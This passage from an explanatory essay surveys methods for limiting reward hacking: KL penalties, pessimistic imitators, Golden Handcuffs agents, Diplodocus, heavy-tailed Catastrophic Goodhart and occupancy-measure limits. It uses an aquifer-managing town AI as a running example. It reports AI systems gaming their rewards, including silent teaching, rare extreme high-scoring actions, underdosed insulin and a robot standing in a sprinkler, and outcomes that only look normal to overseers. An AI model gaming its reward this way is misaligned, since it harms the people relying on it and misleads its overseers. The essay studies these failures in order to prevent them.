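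A budget of 10 nats roughly corresponds to behavior that the reference model would produce once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher repeatedly answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the trained teacher's behavior was further from that of real people than from that of the reference model.

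GPT-3.5-turbo compared the transcripts and judged the original model better than the 10-nat teacher 84.7% of the time and better than the 20-nat teacher 88.7% of the time. The experiment shows that an AI can exploit a learned model of ordinary behavior within a budget that seems tight. It isn't an example of an outcome that only looks normal, because the silence looked odd. It also doesn't confirm the entire theorem, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its high reward.

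Conversation length made little difference to the protection. With the same total budget, longer conversations had at least as large a share of silent turns, even though their average divergence per token was lower. A developer who checked only that each of the town AI's daily decisions was close to ordinary could miss such a change, because after the first few days each decision would look likely given the ones before it.

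In an online discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, a reader suggested checking that outputs look normal at every scale, from single tokens to a high-level summary. A summary of the silent conversations would immediately seem strange.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference model with a pessimistic imitator, which keeps a set of plausible models of the engineer and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns it. Suppose three models predict how the engineer would respond to a drought. They put the probability of rationing at 90%, 70% and 99%, and of extra pumping at 10%, 30% and 1%. The imitator gives rationing 70% and extra pumping 1%. With the remaining 29% probability, it asks a person what to do.

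If the plausible models include an accurate model of the real engineer, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the engineer does. Any policy that stays within a KL budget of the imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the engineer, and it cannot take actions the engineer would never take.

The main problem is that nobody knows how to compute such an imitator for a large model. A group of separately trained models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to recommend that where a mistake could be catastrophic, since the group might miss a possibility that matters. People must also be available to answer the AI's questions. The chance of it asking for help falls toward zero over time, but questions may be most frequent during a crisis, when the engineers are busiest. And an AI that must act much like the engineers can't do everything that a better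 engineer could.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, keep the idea of asking for help but let the AI maximize reward most of the time. Its real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but it starts out believing that a reward of −L, a very large loss, is also possible. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from anything new and a great deal to lose. When the value it predicts falls to −1 or below, it hands control to a mentor, such as a human operator. It also lets mentors take over at random times, less and less often, so it can learn from them.

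They prove that such an AI will never be the first to bring about an event E if

L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

where C is a constant. Each additional bit of complexity in the event doubles the loss that the AI must believe possible. The AI also learns to do at least about as well as its best mentor at almost every step.

"The water table is below its lowest recorded level" is a simple event, so this guarantee could protect the aquifer from unprecedented pumping. But the AI's own record of actions and observations would have to include the water level, and the guarantee doesn't cover levels the engineers have already reached. Ebtekar and Cohen note that their agent isn't computable and that it avoids beneficial novelties as well as harmful ones. The agent might also build a successor without the same restraint.

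### Strong play that stays human

An AI can perform well while staying close to human behavior. The best example comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe and can hardly win without cooperating. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies a version in which players can't talk and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

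The team first trained a model to imitate human games. Their agents, called Diplodocus, then learned by playing against themselves, maximizing their expected score minus a KL penalty for departing from that model. During this practice, some simulated players had a strong penalty and others a weak one. In real games, the agents assumed the other players would play much like people, and used a weak penalty for their own moves.

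In a tournament of 200 games with 62 people, the two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% of the points, compared with 14% for an even split. They were rated first and third among the 43 participants who played at least five games. An agent that learned without human data averaged 13% and came 32nd. During training, the better version of Diplodocus improved its play while still predicting human moves well, whereas agents without the penalty drifted away from human play. Three expert players reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which. Each chose a version of Diplodocus as the strongest agent and as the one they would most like to cooperate with.

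Bakhtin and colleagues caution that the margins of error, about 4 percentage points for each version, are too wide to show that Diplodocus is better than the best human players. But the agents were at least as good as experts. The penalty probably helped because human conventions are useful when the other players are human. A town's AI is in a similar position because residents and engineers plan around what they expect it to do.

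However, the score in Diplomacy is exact, so the agents had no errors in it to exploit. The tournament is good evidence that an AI can remain highly capable when limited in how far it may depart from ordinary behavior, but it doesn't test whether the limit protects against a flawed reward.

Departing from ordinary behavior isn't always harmful. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) describes a reward model trained to avoid overrating answers. Policies optimized against it without a KL penalty ended up far from the reference model and performed better than policies with the penalty. With an ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made performance much worse. This suggests that a KL penalty is partly a substitute for a better reward model. But even a pessimistic reward model can't lower its score for pumping that the digest omits.

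### Rare errors that are very large

How well a KL limit works also depends on how large the errors in a score can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, consider heavy-tailed rewards, where the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. They prove that a policy can then reach any average reward, however high, with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. Such a policy behaves normally almost all the time and very rarely does something with an enormous score.

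Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t² under the reference model. A policy that scores a million once in every 100,000 decisions gains 10 points on average. Scores that high have a chance of 1 in 10^12 under the reference model, so the policy has made them 10 million times as likely. Its KL divergence from the reference model is still only about 0.00015 nats, because such scores remain so rare. If scores instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a policy that gained 10 points by scoring 100 a tenth of the time would have a divergence of about 500 nats.

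If the enormous scores come from errors, the policy is about as useful as the reference model, despite its high reward. If the rare actions do damage, it is worse. Almost every week in the town would still be truly ordinary, so raters who sampled a few hundred weeks would probably never see an exception.

Fortunately, the reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seem to have light tails. They examined the scores that two open models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found little sign of heavy tails, although the results for one set of random texts were ambiguous. They also searched directly for high-scoring text. A system that gave the best text they found in 1% of its responses would depart from its ordinary behavior by more than 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03 points.

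If the errors in a score have light tails, a KL penalty provably leads to real improvement, but only if the errors are also independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think they probably aren't in practice. The errors in a score for the town could also have heavier tails than those in a score for text.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, suggest replacing KL divergence with Rényi divergence, a family of measures that weight large increases in probability more heavily at higher orders. Order 1 is KL divergence, and infinite order is the logarithm of the largest proportional increase, which is what a quantilizer limits. Zhang and colleagues prove that a Rényi limit keeps the achievable reward finite for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. In their experiments, higher orders also kept the reward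 the policy optimized closer to a more trustworthy one.

The choice of measure makes a great difference to rare events. For an event with an original chance of one in a million, the highest probability that each limit allows is:

| Budget | KL divergence | Rényi divergence of order 2 | Largest increase (infinite order) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 9.5% | 0.13% | 0.0003% |
| 10 nats | 76% | 15% | 2.2% |

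The stricter measures also rule out more of the rare actions that would be helpful. None of them does much to restrict an action that engineers already take often.

### Limiting where actions lead

Small changes in what an AI does can add up to a large change in the world. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) demonstrate this in *Correlated Proxies* with a simulated patient who has type 1 diabetes. The AI chooses insulin doses, and its reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than usual each time stays close to ordinary behavior, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

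They therefore limit how much the AI changes the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state and what it does there. Their measure of the change is the χ² divergence, the basis of the Rényi divergence of order 2. Suppose the reward and the true goal have a correlation of r in the states that the reference policy ordinarily visits. Then

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (gain in reward − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

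with both gains in standard deviations. If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, the square root is 0.6, so a gain of more than 0.6 standard deviations in the reward guarantees some true improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no limit on actions alone can give such a guarantee in general.

They compared both kinds of limit in four simulated worlds. In one, a robot waters tomatoes but also earns reward for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes appear to be watered. This is a small version of a town that only looks normal. The table gives the true reward (higher is better), with glucose and traffic figures in thousands.

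| Simulated world | Reference policy | No limit | Best limit on actions | Best limit on states visited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 |
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 |

Limiting the states visited worked better than limiting actions in all four cases. For blood glucose and the pandemic, limiting actions brought essentially no improvement over the reference policy. Each figure is for the limit strength that did best on the true reward, which a real developer wouldn't know. But limits on states visited also worked well over a wider range of strengths.

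For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of limit are the same, because the answer is all that happens. They differ for AI agents that take many steps, such as one that runs a waterworks.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, take this further by training the AI against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the given one. Their method had better worst-case results than Laidlaw and colleagues' in five test environments. The worst reward can be arbitrarily bad in states that the reference policy never visits, so training strongly discourages the AI from entering them.

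This kind of limit suits the aquifer better than the others do. An engineer might do the same pumping on any given night, but the engineers never left the town in a state where the water table had been sinking for three years. To apply the limit, Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish states the AI reaches from states the reference policy reaches, and penalize the AI for those the network can distinguish. The network can learn that the water is unusually low only if the records include data from the wells.
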